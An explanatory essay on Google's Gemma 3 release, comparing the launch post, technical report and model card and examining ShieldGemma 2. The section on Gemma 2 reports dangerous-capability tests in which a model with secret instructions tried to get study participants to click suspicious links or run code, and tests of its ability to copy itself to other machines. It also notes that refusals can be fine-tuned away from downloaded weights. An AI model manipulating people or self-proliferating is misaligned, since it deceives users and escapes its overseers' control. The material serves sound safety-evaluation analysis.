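# Google's Gemma 3 Launch Post and Its Safety Approach (March 2025)

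## Google's open models and their safety tests before Gemma 3

Gemma 3 is a family of AI language models that Google announced on 12 March 2025. Anyone can download the models and run them on their own hardware, whereas Google keeps Gemini, its main line of models, on its own servers. To judge the announcement's short section on safety, readers need to know what changes when a company releases a model for download, and how much Google had published about the safety of Gemma 2, the previous generation.

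### What changes when a company publishes the weights

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion of them. A developer can keep the weights private and let people use the model over the internet through an interface (an API), or it can publish them, which makes the model open-weight. People can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back.

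Google explained the consequences in *Gemma* (2024), its technical report on the first Gemma models. A developer who offers a model through an API can filter its inputs and outputs. People who run downloaded weights have no such filter unless they add one. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose, and Google conceded that it "cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent". *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, says more generally that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

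If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model, the company can patch or withdraw it the same day. With an open-weight model, the company can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Google gave this irreversibility as the reason for its emphasis on safety in the first Gemma release. It also makes testing before release more important, because monitoring and later fixes offer less protection.

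Google releases each Gemma model in two versions, and most of the safety training goes into only one of them. The pre-trained version is trained on huge amounts of text (13 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for the largest Gemma 2) and continues whatever text a user gives it. To make the instruction-tuned version, Google trains the pre-trained model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this step, a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the first model's answers, and the first model learns to give answers that score higher. This later training teaches the model to follow requests and to refuse some of them. The only safety measure in the pre-trained version is Google's filtering of the training data. Google published it anyway, partly so that outside researchers could study how such models work and how to make them safer.

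### The post, the report and the card

A launch post tells developers what is new and where to get it. It has no fixed format and doesn't have to include evidence. The evidence, if Google publishes any, belongs in the technical report, a longer paper on how the company built and tested the models. The model card is a short standard document that goes with the weights. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) compares these cards to nutrition labels, meant for developers who build on a model and policy makers who want to assess its safety. Google researchers proposed the format in 2019, with fields for intended uses, test data, results and caveats. The card should therefore summarize the evidence for a launch post's safety claims, and the report should give the details.

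### The licence

Google released the first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on 21 February 2024. They were free to download. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024), in the version dated 1 April 2024, allows people to use, change and redistribute the models, commercially or otherwise, as long as they pass the same use restrictions on to anyone who receives a copy. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists those restrictions, which include bans on child sexual abuse material, instructions for making illegal substances, malware, fraud, impersonation, pornography, unlicensed medical or legal practice, and attempts to get around safety filters.

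Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", and someone who breaks the terms and loses the licence must delete every copy. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) still contain both clauses for the older models. Google would probably struggle to enforce either one against a person with a copy on a disconnected computer. The remote restriction could work on a hosting service that cooperates. Elsewhere, the clauses give Google grounds to sue if it learns of the breach and can find the person responsible. The models are also easy to request. On the page for Google's *Gemma 2 model card* at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a user logs in, clicks to acknowledge the licence and gets an immediate answer.

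The original terms also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. This clause was the closest thing in the terms to a product recall for users who had done nothing wrong. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) disliked it because much of the appeal of running one's own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. The April text no longer has the clause.

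### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it plans to do when a model has them. Version 2.0 dates from 4 February 2025, five weeks before the Gemma 3 launch. Its main tool is the Critical Capability Level, a threshold of ability at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

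The only threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is "CBRN uplift 1". A model reaches it if its help with dual-use scientific procedures could make a person with few resources substantially more able to cause mass casualties than they would be without generative AI. Before Google makes such a model generally available, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Google also recommends protecting the weights from theft at about the second level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND, because anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

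Taken literally, that should rule out openly releasing any model past the threshold, since publishing the weights defeats the purpose of protecting them from theft. But Google may adjust the recommended security if a model can do nothing meaningfully different from other widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, or if Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The framework gives no method for weighing benefits against risks, and the exception remains in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

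Google promised to regularly test its "most powerful frontier models". Gemma models are smaller relatives of Gemini, so it is far from clear that version 2.0 obliged Google to run the full set of tests on them.

### What Google published about Gemma 2

Google had run most of these tests on Gemma 2, though, and published the numbers. Gemma 2 came out in 2024 in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The Next Web (2024) covered the smallest on 31 July, together with the first ShieldGemma, a set of classifiers for harmful text. The technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), also by the Gemma Team, is the natural comparison for Gemma 3, especially because Google called its later tests "streamlined" in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The Gemma 2 report was also more detailed than Google's *Model Page* for Gemma 1, which lists CBRN tests under "large-scale harm" with results "within acceptable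 thresholds" and no figures.

Google calls these tests assurance evaluations. In *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models, it defined them as tests for governance and review, which a group outside the development team runs on data that the developers do not get to train on. For Gemma 2 they covered the instruction-tuned models and began with a baseline evaluation. Google generated a large number of adversarial requests, and human raters marked each answer as a breach of its content policies or not. The policies cover six areas:

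- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- harmful leaks of personal information
- hate speech and harassment
- dangerous or malicious content
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice against the scientific consensus

Google reported that the violation rate was "significantly lower overall", especially on child safety, but did not give the rate or name the model used for comparison. The report also has nine rows of scores on public benchmarks for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, with mixed results. The 27B model did better than the older 7B model on truthfulness (51.60 against 45.34) but slightly worse on one toxicity measure (8.84 against 8.04, where lower is better).

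The dangerous-capability evaluations are much more specific, testing whether a model can do things that could enable large-scale harm. Google compared the 27B model's results with those of its closed models.

| Test (2024 results) | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: InterCode-CTF | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Hacking: Google's internal suite | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
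| Hacking: Hack the Box | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation: tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation: milestones reached | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Persuasion: clicked a suspicious link | 34% | 18% | 36% |
| Persuasion: looked up an email address | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| Persuasion: ran obscure code | 11% | 14% | 17% |

The hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. Gemma 2 solved 34 of the 76 challenges in InterCode-CTF, the easiest suite, compared with 12 for CodeGemma 7B, an earlier and smaller open model for programming. It also beat Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of Google's first Gemini generation. Google left out challenges that need internet access, so its InterCode scores can't be compared with other people's. Gemma 2 solved almost none of the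 challenges in the harder suites. In a related test, the model had to spot security flaws in code by answering multiple-choice questions. It did little better than chance on most of the datasets, though it reached 72% on one.

Self-proliferation means that a model copies itself to other machines and obtains the computing power to keep running. One of the tasks was to set up a language model on a cloud server. Gemma 2 completed none of the ten tasks, not even the easiest, which was installing a Bitcoin wallet. Google also split the tasks into 45 intermediate steps, the milestones in the table, and the model completed about half of them. The milestone result is more useful because the failure on all ten tasks doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding.

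To test persuasion, Google recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. In one study, participants thought they were talking to a chatbot that would help them learn new things, but the model had secret instructions to get them to click a suspicious link, find a researcher's email address or run obscure code in their browser. About a third clicked the link. Google attributed the model's successes partly to the setting, since people in a paid study tend to trust what they find there. That explanation seems fair, and the figure does not estimate how many people would fall for a phishing message outside a study.

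In another study, 100 people role-played a catch-up between old friends with the model, and 80% reported a personal connection. The model was worse at persuading people to give money or believe falsehoods. Participants who could donate part of a £20 bonus to charity did not give significantly more or less after chatting with Gemma 2 than with no chat. When the model argued for the wrong answer to a factual question, it shifted beliefs by about 1%, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points, and did significantly worse than human persuaders.

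The CBRN test bears most directly on the later Gemma 3 claim, but it is the least detailed part of the report. Google tested the models' knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks with an internal set of multiple-choice questions, and their knowledge of chemical hazards with closed-ended questions by Macknight and colleagues. It concluded that the models' knowledge in these domains "is low", but published no scores, sample questions, or threshold for what counts as low.

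*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on a newer closed model, later explained the reasoning behind such questions. They cover knowledge that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone to cause severe harm, so a model that fails them is less likely to be dangerous, while one that passes needs closer examination. Google had used expert review from the start for the first Gemini models. Experts rated the answers to 50 adversarial questions in each of the biological, radiological and nuclear domains, judging among other things how usable an answer would be for a non-expert. The *Gemma 2* report mentions no such review. Skipping it was reasonable if the scores really were low, but readers have to trust Google about the scores.

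Google also did not describe any test of a retrained Gemma 2 model, although it had said in its first Gemma report that it could not prevent malicious fine-tuning. This omission matters less for the knowledge questions, because removing a model's refusals does not teach it any biology, though further training on the right texts could.

Google's case for releasing the models relied heavily on what other companies had already released. It argued that Gemma 2 would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because there were already many larger and more powerful open models, and it had made nearly the same argument for the first Gemma. The report's scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, lend this some support. Four open models rank above Gemma 2 27B, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.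 But people's preferences between answers are a poor guide to how much a model could help with a weapon. Each open release also makes the same argument easier to use for the next one, because it adds to the models already available.

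## What the launch post, the technical report and the model card say

Gemma 3 came out in four sizes, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and all but the smallest accept images as well as text. Clement Farabet, vice president of research at Google DeepMind, and Tris Warkentin, a director there, announced the models in *Introducing Gemma 3* (2025). They wrote mostly about performance. The largest model runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), and early voters on Chatbot Arena preferred it to some much larger models. They also advertised support for more than 140 languages.

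The launch post has two short paragraphs on safety, in which Farabet and Warkentin wrote that Google had applied "extensive data governance", fine-tuned the models to follow its safety policies and run "robust benchmark evaluations". They added that tests of more capable models often inform Google's view of less capable ones, but that Gemma 3's better performance in science and mathematics (STEM) had prompted specific tests of its potential for misuse in creating harmful substances. They wrote that the results "indicate a low risk level" and referred readers to the technical report for details. Google DeepMind also released the *Gemma 3 model card* (2025) with the weights. The accounts in the post, the report and the model card match only in part.

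| Subject | Launch post | Technical report | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | "Extensive data governance" | Safety and privacy filters, no amounts | Same, plus filters for child abuse material |
| Safety fine-tuning | In line with Google's policies | Six policy areas, two training methods | Nothing |
| Memorised text | Nothing | Less than earlier models, no personal data found | Nothing |
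| Policy violations | No result | "Significantly low", no rate | "Minimal", English prompts only |
| Harmful substances | "Low risk level" | Knowledge "is low", no scores | Nothing |
| Hacking, self-proliferation, persuasion | Nothing | No results | Nothing |

### Safety training

"Data governance" here mostly means filtering. Google screened the training data for child sexual abuse material at several stages, used automated tools to remove some personal and other sensitive information, and filtered for quality and compliance with its content policies. Filtering is arguably the most valuable safety measure for an open-weight model, because a user can't reverse it just by training away the model's refusals. But Google published no figures on how much it removed and did not say whether the filters caught technical material about weapons.

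Google then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models to follow the same six content policies as Gemma 2. The policy on dangerous content covers instructions for harmful activities and encouragement of self-harm, and would apply to a request for help with a weapon. The training combined supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, including refusals, with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

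Safety was a small part of this later training. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Sanseviero and Schmid, 2025), a guide for developers that Google published on the same day, lists four components: human feedback, rewards for correct mathematics, rewards for working code, and distillation, in which the model learns to match the word-by-word predictions of a larger instruction-tuned model that Google did not name. Gemma 3 may have learned some of its refusals from that larger model. Google published no comparison of the model before and after safety training, so outsiders cannot tell how much that training achieved. Google's description of the training repeats the one it gave for Gemma 2 word for word.

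The phrase "robust benchmark evaluations" has even less support. For Gemma 2, Google had published nine rows of scores on bias, toxicity and truthfulness. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* contains dozens of benchmark scores for abilities such as mathematics, coding and reading documents, but none for bias or toxicity.

The technical report's most concrete privacy and safety result, which the launch post omits, is that Gemma 3 reproduces much less of its training data than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. Reproduced passages may include someone's phone number or address. Google sampled passages from across the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. It counted a continuation as an exact copy if every token matched and as an approximate copy if it differed by no more than 10%. The 1B model copied least, and approximate copies were roughly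 24 times as common as exact ones.

Google then ran the copied text through a tool that flags possible personal information. The tool is deliberately oversensitive, yet it flagged nothing in the output of any Gemma 3 model, compared with 0.00026% of the memorised text for Gemma 2. This is good evidence that the models rarely leak personal data by accident. Google did not report testing whether someone could extract a particular person's details with more carefully chosen prompts.

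### Policy violations

Google repeated the baseline evaluation it had used for Gemma 2. The Gemma 3 report describes the result in almost the same sentence, but changes the wording about the violation rate from "significantly lower overall" to "significantly low overall". The new wording no longer makes a comparison, and neither report gives a figure.

The model card has more detail. In it, Google DeepMind wrote that models of all sizes "produced minimal policy violations" for text and images, and that it saw major improvements over earlier Gemma models in child safety, content safety and representational harms such as stereotyping. Several internal teams also red-teamed the models, attacking them to find weaknesses. The results of the assurance evaluations went to the company's Responsibility & Safety Council, which reviews releases.

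All the tests ran without safety filters, which is the right way to test an open-weight model. The claimed "major" improvements are harder to interpret because Google never published a violation rate for Gemma 2. The rate could have dropped from 20% to 5% or from 2% to 1%. It is also unclear which model Google compared Gemma 3 with on images, since Gemma 2 accepted only text, though Google had also released a separate line of image models called PaliGemma.

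The card also discloses that all the prompts were in English, which the launch post and the technical report don't mention. In the post, Farabet and Warkentin had invited developers to "go global" with a model that supports more than 35 languages out of the box and had pre-training in over 140. A developer who builds a chatbot in Bengali or Swahili therefore has no published evidence from Google that the model refuses harmful requests in that language. It may well do so, because training in one language often carries over to others.

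Google did have an automated safety test that covered multiple languages. The *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), published a month after Gemma 3 for one of Google's closed models, reports that the model's violation rate on this test was one percentage point lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. When Google later revised the Gemma 3 card to add a model with 270 million parameters, it left the safety text unchanged, including the sentence about English prompts. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the latest revision to 14 August 2025.

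### Harmful substances

The claim about harmful substances is the only test result in the post's safety section. Google based it on the instruction-tuned models' answers to the same kind of closed-ended knowledge questions it had used for Gemma 2. It again concluded that the models' knowledge "is low", but did not publish scores or a threshold.

Farabet and Warkentin inferred low risk from the model's low knowledge. That inference is reasonable up to a point, because a model can't pass on facts it doesn't have. But readers can't check how low the test scores were, and Google did not explain how it scored refusals. If the model had been trained to refuse dangerous requests and Google counted its refusals as wrong answers, the scores would partly reflect those refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. A user who removed the refusals would then find the model more knowledgeable than the test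 suggested.

Closed-ended questions also don't measure some of the ways a model can help. Gemma 3's larger versions can take in 128,000 tokens at once, enough for several scientific papers, and they can read diagrams and photographs. Someone with the right papers could ask the model to explain a procedure or work out why it failed. The model would then need less knowledge and more skill at reasoning about what the user supplies.

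Some evidence suggests that the improvement was in reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard biology, physics and chemistry questions written by experts, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B scored 34.3% and Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4%. Guessing would give about 25%, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, a much stronger closed model from Google, scored 64.7%. Gemma 3's gain was real but moderate. The pre-trained 27B model didn't improve on the same questions (26.3% for Gemma 2, 24.3% for Gemma 3), and the instruction-tuned model barely improved on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (9.2% to 10.0%). The gain therefore probably came from the later training, which made the model better at using what it already knew. This makes Google's finding of low knowledge easier to believe, but it also means that a knowledge test was a poor way to measure the change that supposedly prompted the test.

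The tests supposedly prompted by Gemma 3's STEM performance were not new. The Gemma 3 report introduces them with the words "Owing to enhanced performance on STEM-related tasks", but the rest of the passage is nearly identical to the one on Gemma 2. Google had decided to test Gemma 3 less than Gemma 2, so on a charitable reading, the STEM gains may have been why it kept these tests while leaving out others. But a reader of the launch post would assume that Google had done extra testing.

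### The missing tests

Google was open in the report about reducing its testing, describing "a streamlined set of evaluations" and writing that it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing". It now reserves in-depth tests of dangerous capabilities for models that may pose a heightened risk. The report has no results on hacking, spotting security flaws, self-proliferation or persuasion, all of which Google had published for Gemma 2. It also doesn't state whether any of these tests were done, so Google probably didn't run them.

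Google kept the CBRN test because Gemma 3 had become better at STEM. By the same reasoning, it should have tested hacking again, because the model had improved at least as much in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the 27B model's score rose from 51.8% to 87.8%. Farabet and Warkentin also promoted its support for function calling, which lets a model operate other software, as a way to build agents that carry out tasks. Gemma 2 had already solved almost half of the easiest hacking challenges with weaker coding skills. A new test might have found no dangerous ability, since solving short coding problems is very different from breaking into a server, but it would have taken little effort because the challenges already existed.

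### Relying on tests of a stronger model

Google's main reason for testing less was the rule of thumb that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about a less capable one. The reasoning is that if the stronger model can't do something dangerous, and the weaker one is no better at anything relevant, the weaker one can't do it either.

The argument depends on which stronger model Google meant, and neither the post nor the report names one. Gemini 1.5 Pro had published results for hacking and persuasion, but it is a doubtful candidate because Google described Gemma 3 27B as comparable to it, and Gemma 3 scored higher on the MATH benchmark (89.0% to 86.5%). Gemini 2.0 is a much better candidate. Its Pro and Flash versions both outscore Gemma 3 27B on all ten benchmarks in the report's main comparison, and Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it had applied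 its Frontier Safety Framework to Gemini 2.0.

But readers had no results for Gemini 2.0 when Gemma 3 came out. In the April 2025 model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google listed tests under the framework without their outcomes and promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities. It released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, with no card. The argument got better support later, when Google found that the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's critical capability levels. 52nlp's *gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025), a Chinese-English edition of the Gemini 2.5 report, also includes this result. If the finding is right, an unmodified Gemma 3 was very unlikely to have reached any of those levels.

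The word "unmodified" matters because Gemini runs behind what its Flash card calls "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering", whereas people can download Gemma. A finding that Gemini is safe because it lacks an ability carries over to Gemma, but a finding that filters and monitoring keep people from misusing an ability it has does not, since a downloaded model has neither. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the European Union's rules for AI developers, the speaker explained a similar shortcut: a company that has shown its largest model to be safe has little left to do for the smaller ones, provided that it applies similar safeguards to them, which would be difficult with Gemma.

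Another difficulty is that a user can train Gemma further on specialised texts until it outperforms a larger general model in that field. To cover this, Google would have to test the stronger model after similar training, or leave a wide margin between its abilities and the danger level. The 22-point gap on GPQA Diamond suggests there was some margin in science. Google published no new hacking result for Gemma 3, so readers can't make even that rough estimate for hacking.

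The rule of thumb is a good reason to skip some tests, and it probably gave the right answer here. But Google should still have named the stronger model and published its results. Without that information, its assurance only refers readers to other tests they couldn't see.

### Relying on other companies' open models

Google also reused its argument from Gemma 2 that the release would add negligible risk because many large open models were already available. The strongest form of this argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what exists. A person who wants help with a poison will use the most helpful model they can get. If another company already offers that model for download, withholding Gemma 3 would deprive thousands of harmless users of a good model without hindering the poisoner. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a paper on assessing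 open releases, likewise argues that a model that only replicates cheap and accessible abilities adds minimal risk.

The premise was weaker for Gemma 3. Google referred to "larger and more powerful open models" in the Gemma 2 report, but to "larger powerful open models" in the Gemma 3 report. The change may only be an edit, but the new wording is more accurate. Only one open model in the report's Chatbot Arena rankings, DeepSeek-R1, had a higher score than Gemma 3 27B (1363 to 1338), compared with four for Gemma 2. Google told developers that Gemma 3 beat its larger rivals, but argued in the safety section that those rivals made it harmless. Both claims can be true, since Arena votes don't measure help with weapons, but the second needs its own evidence.

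The comparison with larger models also leaves out hardware. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and few people own a machine that can run it. Gemma 3 27B needs 54 gigabytes of memory in its original form, but the most compressed version needs about 14, plus some for the conversation, and can run on a good gaming computer. People can rent access to the larger models cheaply, but the companies that host them can log requests and block customers. Nobody monitors a model running on a home computer, so it means little that Google had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma.

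Even when the argument holds for one release, it fails as a policy for a whole industry. Suppose ten companies in turn each publish a model slightly more useful to a poisoner than the best one available. Each company can honestly call its own contribution negligible, so the argument never gives any of them a reason to stop, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first.

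A month before the launch, Google DeepMind had called the security of model weights a collective-action problem, in which one company's precautions lose much of their value unless the others take them too. Google also wrote in the framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This is a fair description of the incentives, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise cites competitive and geopolitical pressure against restraint by a single developer. Given these incentives, though, the argument from existing models looks more like an explanation of why nobody holds back than a finding that a release is safe.

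Google could have measured whether Gemma 3 added little risk by putting its CBRN questions to DeepSeek-R1 and a few other open models and publishing the scores next to Gemma's. Such comparisons were rare. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published two months before the launch, criticizes most research for not evaluating the marginal risk of open models, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the same criticism almost two years later. But such comparisons are feasible, since OpenAI made one before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It tested practical knowledge of dangerous biology and found that leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well.

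## ShieldGemma 2, the image-safety classifier

The launch post's safety section also introduces ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter model that classifies images as acceptable or unacceptable. Farabet and Warkentin called it a "ready-made solution" for image safety. It is an optional download, separate from Gemma 3. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025), Google's post for developers on the same day, recommends using it to screen users' uploads before they reach a model that accepts images, or to screen the output of an image generator.

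ShieldGemma 2 classifies only images, and Gemma 3 outputs only text. ShieldGemma 2 can therefore check the pictures users give Gemma 3, but not Gemma 3's answers or users' typed questions, such as one about poisons.

Google's first ShieldGemma, from 2024, handled text. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes it as three classifiers with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all based on Gemma 2. They check a user's request or a chatbot's reply for sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. A developer could still use one of them to filter Gemma 3's replies.

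ShieldGemma 2 takes one image and one written policy, and returns a probability that the image breaks the policy. Google supplies three policies:

- sexually explicit content: graphic sexual acts, such as pornography or depictions of rape
- dangerous content: anything that facilitates or encourages real-world harm, such as building explosives, promoting terrorism or giving instructions for suicide
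- violence and gore: shocking or gratuitous violence, such as extreme injury or cruelty to animals

The software checks each image against each policy separately, so a full check involves three judgements. Developers can also add their own policies or overwrite Google's, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *ShieldGemma 2*.

### How Google made it

Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues built ShieldGemma 2 by further training the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B model on a mix of synthetic and real images (*ShieldGemma 2* technical report, 2025).

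Google generated about 10,000 artificial images for each policy. Its software built trees of topics, subtopics, settings, regions and artistic styles, then combined branches into prompts for Imagen, Google's image generator. For example, it combined terrorism, weapons, social media, Africa and Pointillism into a request for a Pointillist painting of a man firing a rifle into a market in Marrakech.

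The real images came from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion images with captions. The team ran a text classifier over the captions of a large random sample and kept an image if its caption had more than a 10% chance of breaking a policy. They then randomly selected 120,000 of those images. Filtering by caption is an efficient way to find relevant images, but it can miss a gruesome photograph with a bland caption.

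To cover borderline cases, Google also wrote image prompts that the first ShieldGemma misclassified, taking the verdict of a much larger Gemini-based model as correct.

Gemini 2 Flash generated the training labels, using the policies and a few examples and breaking each decision into smaller questions. For the first ShieldGemma, three people rated each example, and the majority rating became the label. Labeling with a model saves money and makes it quick to add a policy, but it also means that ShieldGemma 2 learned to apply the policies as Gemini did, including its mistakes.

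Zeng and colleagues trained the model to answer only "Yes" or "No" on half of the examples and to add a short explanation on the other half. They intended the explanations to improve its reasoning about safety.

### From "Yes" and "No" to a score

Given an image and a policy, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Only two of them count: "Yes" (the image breaks the policy) and "No". The score is

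$$\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where LL is the logarithm of a word's probability, and T and α are settings that control how confident the scores look.

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "No" has 0.2, then with T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used to test the first ShieldGemma, the exponentials undo the logarithms and the score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. With α = 0.1, it is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. Raising α or T moves every score towards 0.5 but never across it, so these settings only matter to a developer who chooses a different cutoff.

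The choice of cutoff score matters much more. A children's website might block every image that scores above 0.2, while an archive of war photography might block only those above 0.9. This flexibility is an advantage over some rival classifiers, which only label images as safe or unsafe.

### Google's own tests

Readers need four measures to understand the results. Precision is the share of flagged images that break the policy. Recall is the share of policy-breaking images that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that the classifier flags.

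The table gives results, as percentages, on Google's internal benchmark, which has about 500 artificial images per policy. GPT-4o mini is a small closed model from OpenAI, and LlavaGuard is an open image-safety classifier, which Google tested with its own policies.

| Policy and measure | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit: precision | 87.6 | 77.7 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
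| Sexually explicit: recall | 89.7 | 87.9 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| Sexually explicit: F1 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Dangerous content: precision | 95.6 | 75.9 | 84.4 | 82.3 |
| Dangerous content: recall | 91.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 89.6 |
| Dangerous content: F1 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| Violence and gore: precision | 80.3 | 78.2 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Violence and gore: recall | 90.4 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
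| Violence and gore: F1 | 85.0 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

The comparison with plain Gemma 3 4B is the most informative because it shows the effect of the extra training, which raised F1 by between 5 and 10 points. The borderline cases contributed 2.4 points on dangerous content and 2.7 on violence, but nothing on sexual content.

The lead over the other two models is harder to interpret. Google made both the test images and the artificial training images with its own image pipeline, which gave ShieldGemma 2 an advantage. Google also used the best thresholds for ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3, but without them ShieldGemma 2's F1 falls by only 0.8%.

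Some of the published numbers are also wrong or inconsistent. Zeng and colleagues report an average "PR-AUC" of 89.1%, which should measure performance across all thresholds, but 89.1 is exactly the mean of the three F1 scores. Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, on its own site, and *ShieldGemma 2 model card*, on Hugging Face, both give LlavaGuard an F1 of 55.7 on dangerous content. The technical report gives it 80.3 with LlavaGuard's original policies and 85.8 with Google's. The cards therefore make LlavaGuard look much worse than Google's later figures do.

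For an external test, Google turned to UnsafeBench, a public set of about 10,000 images with labels for eleven kinds of unsafe content. It took test images labelled as sexual, violent or self-harm and relabelled them under its own three policies, which left 603 images. (The report's text says that the images for dangerous content came from the self-harm category, but a caption in its appendix says "illegal activity".)

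On sexual content, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 64.2, ahead of GPT-4o mini (57.1), Gemma 3 (50.4) and LlavaGuard (42.1). For the other two categories, Google reported false positive rates instead because so few violating images remained. On violence, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1% of acceptable images, compared with 37.5% for GPT-4o mini. However, a classifier can get a low false positive rate by flagging very few images, and Google did not report recall, which would show how many of the violent images each model caught.

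On dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 raised more false alarms (11.3%) than GPT-4o mini (7.7%) or Gemma 3 (6.2%). It also caught every dangerous image, while the other two models each caught 80%. Google did not say how many dangerous images there were, so the other models could each have missed just one image out of five.

Relabelling was reasonable because UnsafeBench counts as sexual some images that Google's policy allows, and a classifier shouldn't be penalized for following its instructions. But Google wrote the policies, trained the model on them and then decided which test images broke them, so the results measure agreement with Google. Zeng and colleagues do limit their claim of state-of-the-art performance to "our policies". That narrower claim has decent support against the three models they tested, but it is much less informative for a developer with different rules.

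ShieldGemma 2's F1 on sexual content drops from 88.6 to 64.2, but this doesn't prove that the model is poor at judging images from outside Google. F1 tends to fall when violations are scarcer, and the other models' scores fell too.

### When violations are rare

Violations are far more common in a benchmark than on most websites, and this makes a huge difference to how useful a flag is.

In Google's violence benchmark, 32% of the images break the policy, or 160 out of 500, leaving 340 acceptable ones. The classifier's recall is 90.4%, so it catches about 145 of the 160 violent images. Its precision is 80.3%, so about four fifths of the images it flags are violent, and the rest, about 35, are acceptable. The false positive rate is therefore 35 out of 340, or roughly 10%.

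If people upload 10,000 images to a website and 1% of them are violent, the classifier catches about 90 of the 100 violent images. It also flags about 10% of the other 9,900, or about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 8% of its flags are correct, even though its error rates are the same as before.

The 4.1% rate from UnsafeBench would produce about 400 false alarms. If recall stayed at 90%, fewer than one flag in five would be correct. Real traffic may differ from both benchmarks. A site with mostly holiday photographs and receipts would probably produce fewer false alarms, and a horror-film fan site would produce more.

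Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged images. A moderator could review a thousand images in an afternoon, which is much better than reviewing ten thousand. Deleting flagged images automatically would anger many innocent users. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more violent images through.

### How ready-made is it?

Google is more cautious in its technical documents than in the launch post. In the model cards, it warns that ShieldGemma 2 is "highly sensitive" to how a user words the policy and might perform unpredictably when the wording is ambiguous. This is a problem because the option to write a custom policy is one of the product's main attractions. Google fine-tuned the model only on its own three policies and published no results for any others.

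Other classifiers have the same problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) introduces a test that pairs each of 265 images with seven or eight policies on average, so the right answer changes while the image stays the same. It reports that existing image classifiers, including specialised ones, "remain brittle" when the policy changes.

Zeng and colleagues list further limits. ShieldGemma 2 isn't designed to judge harm that arises from the combination of an image and the text on it, such as a threat written across an otherwise harmless photograph of a school. Many abusive memes work this way. It looks at one image at a time, so it can't account for earlier messages in a conversation that change what the image means. It has no built-in policy on hate symbols or harassment, although the first ShieldGemma covered hate speech and harassment in text. Kurniawan and colleagues wrote that Google hoped to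 cover more kinds of harm.

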